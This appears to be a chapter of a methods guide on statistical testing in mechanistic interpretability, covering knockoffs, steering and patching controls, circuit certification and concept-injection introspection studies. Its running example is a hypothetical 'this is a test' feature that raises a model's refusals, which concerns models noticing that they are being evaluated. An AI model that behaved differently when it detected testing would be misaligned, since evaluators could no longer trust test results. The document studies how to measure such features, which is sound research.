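A team that screens hundreds of dictionary features needs a control for each one. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) developed model-X knockoffs for this kind of problem. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same statistical relationships with the other features but adds no information about the label once the real features are known. If a real feature predicts the label no better than its copy, the team has no reason to select it.

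*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the method to sentiment in 4,096 film-review sentences. It screened the 512 features with the highest average activation from a dictionary of 32,768 for one layer of Pythia-70M.

To build the copies, Enkhbayar treated the 512 activations as if they followed a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. For a sentence with activations *x*, measured from their averages, the copy is

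*x̃* = *x* − *s*Σ⁻¹*x* + noise,

where the noise is normal with covariance 2*sI* − *s*²Σ⁻¹ and *I* is the identity matrix. The copies then have the same covariances with one another as the originals. Each copy also has the same covariance with every other feature as its original does. Only the covariance between a feature and its own copy is lower, by *s*. The formula does not use the sentiment labels.

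Enkhbayar then fitted a logistic regression that predicted sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. The statistic for feature *j* is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient:

*W*ⱼ = |*b*ⱼ| − |*b̃*ⱼ|.

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its copy, so its *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with *W* at or below −*t* therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones have *W* at or above *t*. The procedure selects every feature with *W* ≥ *t*, using the smallest *t* for which

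(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.10.

Adding 1 makes the estimate slightly conservative, and Candès and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the false discovery rate at or below 10%. Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The ratio stays below 0.10 only if at most 11 features had a *W* of −0.158 or lower.

Even with no negative values, the ratio in this formula is 1 divided by the number of features selected, so the procedure selects either at least ten features or none. It could therefore never select any of the four candidates A to D.

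### What the knockoff result assumes

The null hypothesis is that a feature adds no information about the label once the other features are known. Two identical features would therefore both count as null, even if each tracked sentiment well. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry noise or spurious correlations, but some may be redundant, and others may have effects too weak to detect. A selected feature is associated with sentiment given the other 511. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this does not show that the model uses the feature.

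The guarantee also requires the team to know the joint distribution of the features. Many sparse autoencoder features have activations that are usually zero and occasionally large, so a normal distribution describes them poorly. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested normal-based copies on simulated variables with unusually frequent extreme values and on sparse variables where 30 out of 100 were active at a time. In both cases the false discovery rate exceeded its 10% target.

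Other evidence is more encouraging. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) used normal-based copies for HIV mutation data, and the false discovery rate stayed near its 20% target in almost all cases, even though the data are categorical. In *Robust inference with knockoffs*, Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) prove that the possible inflation of this rate grows with the error in estimating each feature's distribution given the others. They note that actual inflation may be far below their worst-case bound.

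The sparse simulation resembles dictionary features more closely than the mutation data do, so a team should check the procedure on its own activations. *Deep Knockoffs* describes how to do this. The team keeps the real activations, generates artificial labels from a few features it chooses, and runs the procedure many times. Because it knows which features determine the labels, it can count false selections.

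### What a list controlled at 10% means for the next gate

The 10% limit on false positives applies only to the average over repeated studies. A particular list of 129 features could therefore contain many more than the roughly 13 false ones expected on average. Enkhbayar overstates the guarantee in writing that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

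Suppose a team has 129 features labeled "this is a test" and tests whether each one raises refusals. It divides an alpha of 0.05 by 129, so each causal test has a significance threshold of about 0.0004. This correction controls the risk of claiming an effect that does not exist, but not the risk that a feature with a real effect is mislabeled.

Suppose 116 features are correctly labeled and six of them raise refusals. Three of the 13 mislabeled features also raise refusals, perhaps because they track harmful content. If the causal tests are powerful, all nine features pass. The team claims that nine representations of being tested make the model more cautious, and three of those claims are false even though every causal test result was correct. The chance of at least one false claim is close to 100%, not 5%. The share of false claims has also risen from 10% to 33%, because the mislabeled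 features were more likely to pass the causal gate.

The simplest remedy is to use the list only as a screen and retest a few strong candidates on new data with the graph from the previous section. The familywise guarantee then covers only the tests on the new data.

A team that wants to keep a long list can take the largest p-value among the links in each feature's chain, as in the intersection–union test, and apply a false-discovery-rate procedure to those values. The conditional randomization test, also from Candès and colleagues, produces p-values, which knockoffs do not. The team repeatedly replaces one feature's activations with values drawn from their distribution given the other features, and counts how often the artificial feature looks at least as important as the real one. This requires the same knowledge of the distribution as knockoffs and far more computing. A p-value of 0.0004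 takes about 2,500 draws for each feature.

### How a feature can pass this gate wrongly

The most common danger is a weak null, since almost any difference between two sets of texts can reject it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features they examined, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature met all of their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

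Those criteria are strict. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting tokens, which makes finding an effect more likely. A language model that keeps searching will also probably find some counterexample to any feature. A fairer gate would set a maximum rate of false activations on counterexamples written in advance. In the running case, these could be ordinary requests that contain phrases like "choose the correct answer".

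A wrong label can also pass if the team chooses it after looking at the results. Suppose the label "this is a test" fails. The team looks at the prompts that activated the feature and tries "this is an exam", then "someone is checking my work". If it tries 20 wrong labels on the same prompts, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team can use the prompts to think of a better label, but it needs new prompts to test that label.

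The same problem arises when a team finds and tests a feature on the same data. Suppose a team scores 10,000 independent features, all unrelated to testing, on 50 test prompts and 50 ordinary ones. Each feature's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058, and the best will typically reach about 0.72. If the team tested that feature against guessing as if it were the only candidate, the p-value would be below 0.0001, even though the feature's expected AUROC on new prompts is 0.5.

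## Testing whether the feature causes the behavior

If the "this is a test" feature passes the existence gate, the team next has to change the feature and see whether refusals change. It can add to the feature (steering), remove it (ablation), or copy in its value from another prompt (patching). Each intervention tests something different and can change refusals for reasons unrelated to the claim.

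### What each intervention can show

The simplest form of ablation sets the feature's strength to zero, but zero is not always a neutral value. If the strength averages 4 on ordinary requests and 9 on test questions, zero is unusual for both. To remove the sign of a test, the team should set the strength to 4, which researchers call mean ablation.

Activation patching takes three runs of the model, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, explain. Researchers run the model on an original prompt, then on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant signal, and then a third time with one activation swapped between the two. When they patch a single direction from prompt A into prompt B, the new activation is

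patched *x*_B = *x*_B + (*p*_A − *p*_B)*v*,

where *v* is the feature's direction, and *p*_A and *p*_B are the feature's strengths on the two prompts. Patching one direction is therefore the same as steering with a different push for each pair of prompts.

The swap can go either way. Putting an altered value into the original run tests necessity, or whether the behavior depends on that part of the model. Restoring an original value in the altered run tests sufficiency, or whether that part is enough to bring the behavior back. The two tests can disagree when a behavior involves two parts, A and B:

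| How the parts combine | Remove A from a working run | Restore A alone in a failing run |
|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | No change | Behavior returns |
| Both parts are needed | Behavior disappears | No change |

Language models often have backup components that take over when researchers ablate the main ones, so a feature can matter even if removing it changes nothing.

In the running case, rejecting the causal null (*D* ≤ 5 points) shows that raising the feature is enough to make the model more cautious. It does not show that the feature explains the model's caution during real tests, which is the more important claim for safety testing. To support that claim, the team would take borderline requests that look like tests, set the feature to its ordinary level, and measure how far refusals fall. The team can make both claims only if both hypothesis tests pass, each at the full alpha.

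### Controls for the causal gate

The random push in *D*, scaled to the same length as the feature's push, is a weak control. In a space with *d* dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√*d*, or 0.016 when *d* is 4,096. A random push therefore barely moves activations along whatever directions control refusals, and pushes along many meaningful directions would change refusals more.

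The team also needs more than one random direction, because a single one may be unusually active or inert. It can use the average over all of them as the comparison in *D*, then rank the feature among them with the formula used earlier for randomized networks. With fewer than 19 random directions, the p-value cannot reach 0.05, however many prompts the team uses.

Steering with other features is a harder test. The team should find these features with the same method, scale them to the same length, and include some that could plausibly raise refusals, such as "harmful content" or "formal wording". If "formal wording" raises refusals just as much, the team can still report that its direction affects refusals, but the effect is no longer evidence for the label. The steering results for GPT-OSS-20b show why this control matters, since sycophancy features worked about as well as scheming features.

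Steering may also have damaged the model, for example by making it refuse everything rather than making it usefully more cautious. To check for this, the team can give the steered model plainly harmless requests and unrelated factual questions. It can require that refusals of the harmless requests rise by less than 2 percentage points and that accuracy on the factual questions falls by less than 2 percentage points. As in an equivalence test, the team has to reject the hypothesis that either change is at least that large.

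Ablation can do similar damage. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that can perform a task. When they set the activations outside a circuit to zero, accuracy fell to near chance in models with 410 million parameters or more. Replacing those activations with averages preserved more accuracy, between 0.14 and 0.68. A large effect from zero ablation may therefore be due more to the ablation method than to the loss of the feature.

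### When a patch creates the effect it measures

An intervention can also pass all these controls by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a number *x* and returns it unchanged. Its three hidden units hold

(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*),

and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The unit *h*₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The unit *h*₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Only *h*₃ carries the signal.

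Patching along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, from an input of 5 into an input of 3, changes the hidden units from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The network never uses this direction to compute its output, yet the patch produces the correct output for an input of 5, as though the direction stored the input. This happens because the direction is correlated with the input through *h*₁ and can change the output through *h*₂.

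Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences about two people. If Mary and John go to a store and John hands over some milk, for example, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They trained a direction so that patching it would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

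| What they patched | In an MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, minus the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

An MLP layer is one of the processing steps that write to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found that patching a whole MLP layer slightly helped the model choose the correct name, but patching one direction inside the layer removed nearly half of the model's preference for that name. Most of that effect disappeared once they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output. When they ran the same test on a direction in the residual stream, most of the effect remained, and they concluded that the model uses that direction.

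In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine how often a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Their reference is whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation and involves no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole activation moves the output by 1 and a direction within it moves the output by 3, the rest must move it by −2.

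In six small models, directions trained with a standard objective had significantly larger effects than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites (parts of a sentence at particular layers). The median excess at those sites was 14% of the effect of replacing the whole input. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had an effect even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, but most of these effects were small.

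Much of the excess came from the training objective, which kept rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this just before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. The standard objective produced directions whose median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the input, depending on the model. Directions trained to match the effect of replacing the input missed it by a median of only 3%. Even the successful residual-stream direction in GPT-2 scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. It may be correctly located, but by this standard its score overstates how much the model relies on it.

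Researchers disagree about whether to call these results illusions. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and others dispute the idea of a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but find it implausible that this would happen in so many layers. Researchers can apply a causal gate without settling this, because on either account that layer as a whole does not normally transmit the effect.

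The cap on steering strength in the running case does not prevent this problem. In the tiny network, the patch raised the direction's strength from its normal value for an input of 3 to that for an input of 5. Both values are within the natural range, but the patch also moved *h*₂ to a value it never takes without the patch.

The team therefore also needs a whole-state comparison. It can write pairs of borderline requests that differ only in whether they contain a sign of a test, copy the whole activation from the test version into the ordinary version, and measure the change in refusals. If this raises refusals by 1 point and steering raises them by 12, most of the 12 points do not reflect what the model normally does at that site. A small whole-state effect at one token is weaker evidence against the feature, because the model may carry the same signal at other tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz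 allowed for this by also patching each site together with another part of the sentence, and the learned directions still had larger effects than the patches at 15,998 sites.

A probe or sparse autoencoder direction is less prone to this kind of inflation, because its training does not reward changes in behavior. But a team that tries 20 such directions and keeps the one that steers best is also selecting for a large effect.

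### Certifying an effect while the results come in

Researchers often check an experiment's results as it runs and stop when the results look convincing. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, the method proposed in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) accounts for this.

The method starts by defining the causal quantity as an average,

θ = E[*Y*(*X*, *I*)],

where *X* is an input drawn from a stated population, *I* is an intervention drawn from a stated set, and *Y* is a score between 0 and 1. For patching, the score is the share of the original behavior that the patch restores:

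*Y* = (patched − altered) / (original − altered),

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. In the running case, the team could give the same request to the model twice, once with the feature raised and once with a random push. The difference in refusals is −1, 0 or 1, and adding 1 and halving it gives a score between 0 and 1. The threshold of 5 percentage points then becomes an average score of 0.525.

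The method then calculates a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that gets updated as data arrive. With 95% probability, all the intervals in the series contain the true average, so the team can look as often as it likes. The simpler version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1. After *n* trials, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by

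*b*ₙ = √(ln(2/αₙ) / 2*n*), where αₙ = 6α/(π²*n*²).

The αₙ sum to α over all *n*, so the total error is at most α. This protection widens the intervals. After 2,000 trials, *b*ₙ is 0.070, compared with a margin of 0.030 for a single look planned in advance.

The rule for certification is to stop and pass the claim once the lower end of the interval reaches the threshold. If the budget runs out first, the claim is not certified. A study with too little data therefore fails the gate. (Stopping early at one gate also requires a rule for the gates that follow.)

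The more efficient version treats each possible average *m* as a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and multiplies it after each trial by

1 + λ(*Y* − *m*),

where λ is a stake chosen before the trial. If the true average is *m*, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rules out any *m* for which the capital reaches 20. Suppose every score is 0.97, the stake is 0.5, and the team wants to rule out an average of 0.90. The capital grows by 3.5% per trial and passes 20 after 88 trials. Hoeffding bounds take far longer because they ignore how little the scores vary.

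Asiaee tested both versions on GPT-2 Small with the same task about names. Each circuit was a set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The table shows how many samples, up to a limit of 2,000, were needed to certify that restoring a circuit recovers at least 90% or 95% of the behavior.

| Circuit | Estimated recovery | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.90, betting | 0.95, betting |
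|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | Not certified | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | Not certified | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

Betting reduced the amount of testing needed to certify the full circuit by a factor of 18. But a circuit of only three heads reached 0.90 almost as quickly, so certification does not show that all 13 heads are needed or that no other circuit works. Because scores are capped at 1, a patch that moves the output by three times the expected amount scores the same as an exact match, which hides the kind of excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found. A team using this score should also report the uncapped effects.

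The savings may be smaller for refusals, where individual results vary more. The savings depend on how often the model responds the same way to a request under both pushes. Paired comparisons can still benefit. In one of Asiaee's paired comparisons, the margin shrank from 0.067 with Hoeffding bounds to 0.016 with betting bounds.

Changing the set of interventions can reverse the result. Asiaee simplified a network that recognizes handwritten digits by keeping 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial replaced some of the retained units' values with their values for another image and checked whether the original and simplified networks still made the same prediction. When each unit had a 50% chance of being replaced, no simplified network could be certified at 0.90, and the best estimate was 0.689. With a 10% chance, the same network scored 0.990 and was certified after 64 trials.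 Both results are valid, but they apply to different interventions. Similarly, the claim that the feature affects refusals at its natural strength is separate from the claim that it affects them at three times that strength.

Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they also sample from the original set and reweight the results. Concentrating on these interventions was more useful for finding failures than for certifying success. For one highly faithful network, it raised the number of trials needed for certification from 64 to 131.

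Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not identification. It can show that a patch has an effect of a certain size under stated conditions, but not that the patched feature represents what the team says it does. A precise estimate of an illusory effect would still pass, and the identification assumptions that Lin and Liu ask for are still needed.

### Early hypothesis tests for circuits

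Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made an earlier attempt to bring significance tests to this field in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which introduced three strict tests for circuits. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a given example. The independence test checks whether the model's performance with the circuit removed is unrelated to the full model's performance. The minimality test checks whether the circuit is free of unnecessary connections.

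The tests were applied to two synthetic circuits built into models and four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
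| Indirect object (the task about names) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject. Failures are therefore more informative than passes. Too little data makes a gate easier to pass, when it should make it harder. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real defects. Asiaee's rule avoids this problem because it certifies a circuit only when there is enough evidence for it.

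Shi and colleagues also found that removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model. But under one common form of patching, removing the greater-than or indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. They could also remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections without making it less faithful to the model, so many of the connections researchers had included were unnecessary.

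These tests took each circuit as given. Later studies asked whether researchers would find the same circuit again with different data or settings.

### How much results depend on analytic choices

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact causal effect of individual connections in GPT-2 Small. Across inputs from the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. When they used a widely used fast approximation instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

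Méloux and colleagues repeated the search for circuits in three models and three tasks. They compared pairs of circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of connections the two share divided by the number that appear in either. When they resampled the same dataset 100 times, the average overlap was 0.56. When they paraphrased the prompts, it was 0.80. Some changes to the search settings had much larger effects. In one case, a circuit's overlap with the most typical circuit for the same model and task was only 0.09. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

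Low overlap between circuits does not necessarily mean that they work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in a random sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits, using five models, five token sets and three repetitions. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits for the same token set and 0.366 between circuits for different sets.

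Despite these differences, the circuits were largely interchangeable. Some connections appeared only in circuits for one set of tokens. Adding them to a shared core improved accuracy on the other sets 81–97% as much as it did on that set. In the four larger models, adding connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strictest shared core lacked. Swapping internal states between sets also preserved the computation at least 94% of the time in those models.

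The study included a positive control, which makes the result more convincing. The researchers trained small models to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorized table, and confirmed by direct ablation that six of them used different components for the two rules. The same analysis then correctly detected different mechanisms in all six. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

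Mahale (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity* by varying the analysis instead of the tokens. The preregistered study of GPT-2 Small on the task about names combined different search objectives, ablation methods, altered prompts, metrics, size thresholds, prompt wordings and random seeds. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behavior occurs and how many components are involved.

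Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, attributed the behavior to early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, to late layers. Using a single metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Some of the disagreement arose because the circuits varied greatly in size, but among circuits of equal size, statements about location alone still differed 27.1% of the time.

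Mahale argues that these circuits, unlike those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, do not share a mechanism. The evidence is a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. Kappa measures how much more often two circuits succeed or fail on the same examples than their accuracy would predict, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the least accurate circuits were right on only about half of the examples. Circuits that perform the task badly provide little evidence of how the full model does it. Kappa can also be near zero for good circuits. If two circuits are each right 95% of the time and err on different examples, they agree on about 90% of examples but have a kappa of about zero. Mahale did not test whether parts of one circuit work in another, and that test provided the copying study's main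 evidence for a common mechanism.

The copying study is also limited, because its task was designed to need only one mechanism and its main analysis kept the search method fixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues did, however, try a second search method. It selected quite different connections, and they again found no consistent specialization. Neither study covers large models or tests a single feature like the one in the running case.

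The two results are compatible. Different-looking circuits can carry out the same computation, as in the copying task, while conclusions drawn from a circuit's layout depend on the method used to find the circuit. A causal gate should therefore test what an intervention does, and the team should not infer a mechanism from where the selected components are. If the team wants to claim that the feature acts through particular layers, it needs a separate hypothesis and evidence that the result holds under other reasonable analyses.

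### What to fix before the causal test

The team has to make the following choices before it sees how the interventions affect refusals. The numbers are illustrative.

| Choice | Example for the running case | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and site | The direction from the existence test, at one layer and the last token of the prompt | Picking whichever direction or layer steers best |
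| Strength | The feature's median strength on real test questions | Pushing the feature beyond its natural range |
| Value for ablation | The feature's average on ordinary requests | Mistaking damage for necessity |
| Comparison directions | 99 random directions and 10 other features, all scaled to the same length | Crediting the label with an effect that many directions have |
| Whole-state reference | Matched requests with and without a sign of a test; copying the whole activation must also raise refusals | Counting an effect that only the intervention creates |
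| Damage limits | Less than a 2-point change on harmless requests and factual questions | Calling a broken model cautious |
| Scoring | One written definition of refusal, with empty or garbled responses counted as non-refusals | Choosing a favorable score afterward |
| Stopping | A fixed number of prompts, or a confidence sequence with a maximum budget | Stopping on a lucky run |

Scoring rules can matter as much as the intervention. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored their strictest shared core once with only the selected connections and once with every outgoing connection from the selected components. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under the looser rule, depending on the model.

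Suppose the team could reasonably use any of three steering strengths. If it runs all three and reports the best, the chance of a false claim can approach 15%. It can instead choose one strength and limit its claim to that strength, or use the intersection–union rule, which requires the effect to pass at all three. Requiring all three makes a real effect harder to establish, but it lets the team say that the result does not depend on which of them it chose.

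## Testing whether the self-report depends on the feature

The team tests the report link much as it tests the causal link. It raises the "this is a test" feature and counts how often the model answers yes to "Is this a test?". But a model can give the right answer for reasons unrelated to the feature. It may infer the answer from the prompt, or the intervention may make it say yes to everything. The test must make the null hypothesis, *R* ≤ 10 percentage points, hard to reject in those cases.

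### Four criteria for a self-report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes four criteria for counting a model's statement about itself as introspective. The table applies them to the running case.

| Criterion | Requirement | A "yes" that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description of the internal state is correct | The model says yes while the feature is at its ordinary level |
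| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | The model says yes because the prompt is multiple choice, whatever the feature's value |
| Internality | The state affects the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written | The model has just refused a request and infers from its refusal that this is a test |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its own state, instead of turning the state directly into words | The push makes the word "yes" more likely and does nothing else |

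Researchers can check the first three with measurements and interventions. Lindsey did not demonstrate the fourth directly, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that accurate reports alone could never establish it. A simple rule that announced an alteration whenever an activation vector grew too long would be accurate without representing the system's own states. They also note that a model reads its own activations when it classifies the sentiment of a text, and nobody calls that introspection.

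As in the sentiment example, "Is this a test?" is a question about the prompt, so a model that uses the feature to answer it may be doing ordinary classification. Rejecting the report null therefore supports the claim that the model's answer depends on the feature, but the team would need a separate test to claim that the model knows it represents being tested.

### Concept injection and its results

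Lindsey's main method is concept injection, which means adding a concept's activation vector to a model and asking whether the model notices. It works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations on "Tell me about bread", for example, and subtract the average for other words. The difference is the vector for "bread".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
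3. On injection trials, add the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer. On clean trials, add nothing.
4. Have another language model judge whether the answer reports an injection and names the right concept.

The table compares Lindsey's results for Claude with results for open models from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026). Ranges show how the rate varied with the layer or strength of the injection.

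| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False reports on clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma3-27B before chat training | 39.5–41.7% | – | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

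The rates are not fully comparable. The Claude figure is for the best layer and strength, while both Gemma chat rows use a weaker injection than the one that worked best. Lederman and Mahowald left garbled and off-topic answers out of their percentages, and strong injections produced many of those. Clean trials matter because, before chat training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one (fourth row).

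Lindsey also tested other Claude models, which succeeded less often. Versions trained to avoid refusals sometimes had high false-report rates.

### What the null has to exclude

Three other explanations could produce a high rate of "yes" answers after an injection. Each needs its own control.

| Explanation | Control in concept injection | Control in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| A general shift toward "yes" | Inject the same vector and ask unrelated questions whose answer is no | Also ask "Is this an ordinary request?", where "yes" should become less common |
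| Detection of any disturbance, whatever its content | Inject random directions and other concepts; create an oddity through the prompt alone | Push "formal wording" and "harmful content" equally hard and ask "Is this a test?" |
| The concept leaks straight into the output | Stop the injection before the question; use answers unrelated to the concept | Push only on the request, and have the model answer with a letter whose meaning changes from trial to trial |

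*R* already subtracts the effect of a random push, but that is as weak a control here as it is for the causal link.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) showed how completely a shift toward "yes" can explain a result. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought in a sentence. The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities). The same injection raised it by 3.22 logits on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

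The example also shows how the choice of score can create an impressive result. Detection accuracy for that injection was 97.3%, but only because the scoring counted any rise above the model's usual preference as a detection. The injection raised the preference from its usual −3.96 to an average of −0.77, which still favors "no".

Control questions with very obvious answers can hide such a shift. A rise of 3 logits takes a 10% chance of "yes" to about 69%, but a 0.1% chance only to about 2%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that injections into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. A team should therefore choose control questions on which the model is about as unsure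 as it is on the real question, or compare logits.

A general shift toward "yes" does not explain every result. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions in Claude. Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, tested the explanation in Gemma by pushing the model in opposite directions. If detection depended only on how far a push moved the model toward "yes", a push and its opposite could not both cause detection. For pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, both directions caused detection 23.3% of the time. The shift toward "yes" therefore seems to vary between models, so a team has to run the control on its own model.

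### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it named "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept.

The paper's other experiments separate detection from naming. When the injection stopped before the model began its answer, the model reported an injection almost as often, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. For injections at layer 35, they came after about 43 words, compared with about 12 for wrong names. Much of the success at naming is therefore probably leakage, in which the continuing injection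 gradually steers the text toward the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that, at many layers, Qwen answered yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer and strength where this problem was small, it answered that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers. Reports of injection were still more common than these false claims, so they conclude that some real detection remains.

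Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish an injection from an odd prompt. In their "gaslight" condition, they inject nothing, but the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false reports on clean trials, but they often labeled the gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed this version.

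Singh and colleagues acknowledge that these failures do not prove that the models lack access to their own states. A model could represent the content of a state without representing its source. A prompt about being obsessed with bread presumably also makes "bread" prominent in the activations, so a model that reports an unusual thought is not entirely wrong.

In the running case, the answer needs to be specific to the feature. Suppose raising "this is a test" increases "yes" answers by 25 points, but raising "formal wording" or "harmful content" increases them by 22. The model may be treating any unusual state as a sign of a test. The team should therefore require the feature to increase "yes" answers more than each comparison direction does, by a margin set in advance.

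### Locating an injection among ten positions

A multiple-choice task avoids the shift toward "yes". In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues showed three models a list of ten labeled words. They kept the text identical and either added a concept vector at one word or made no change. The model had to give the label of the altered position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written and no second model had to judge the response.

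They repeated the task with digits, letters and number words as labels, each in order and shuffled. The table gives the averages over these six settings. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" on clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

The averages combine very different results. With shuffled digits, LLaMA named the right position in 36% of injected trials but answered "none" in only 13% of clean trials. It nearly always named a position, so in that setting it could partly locate an injection but could not tell whether there had been one.

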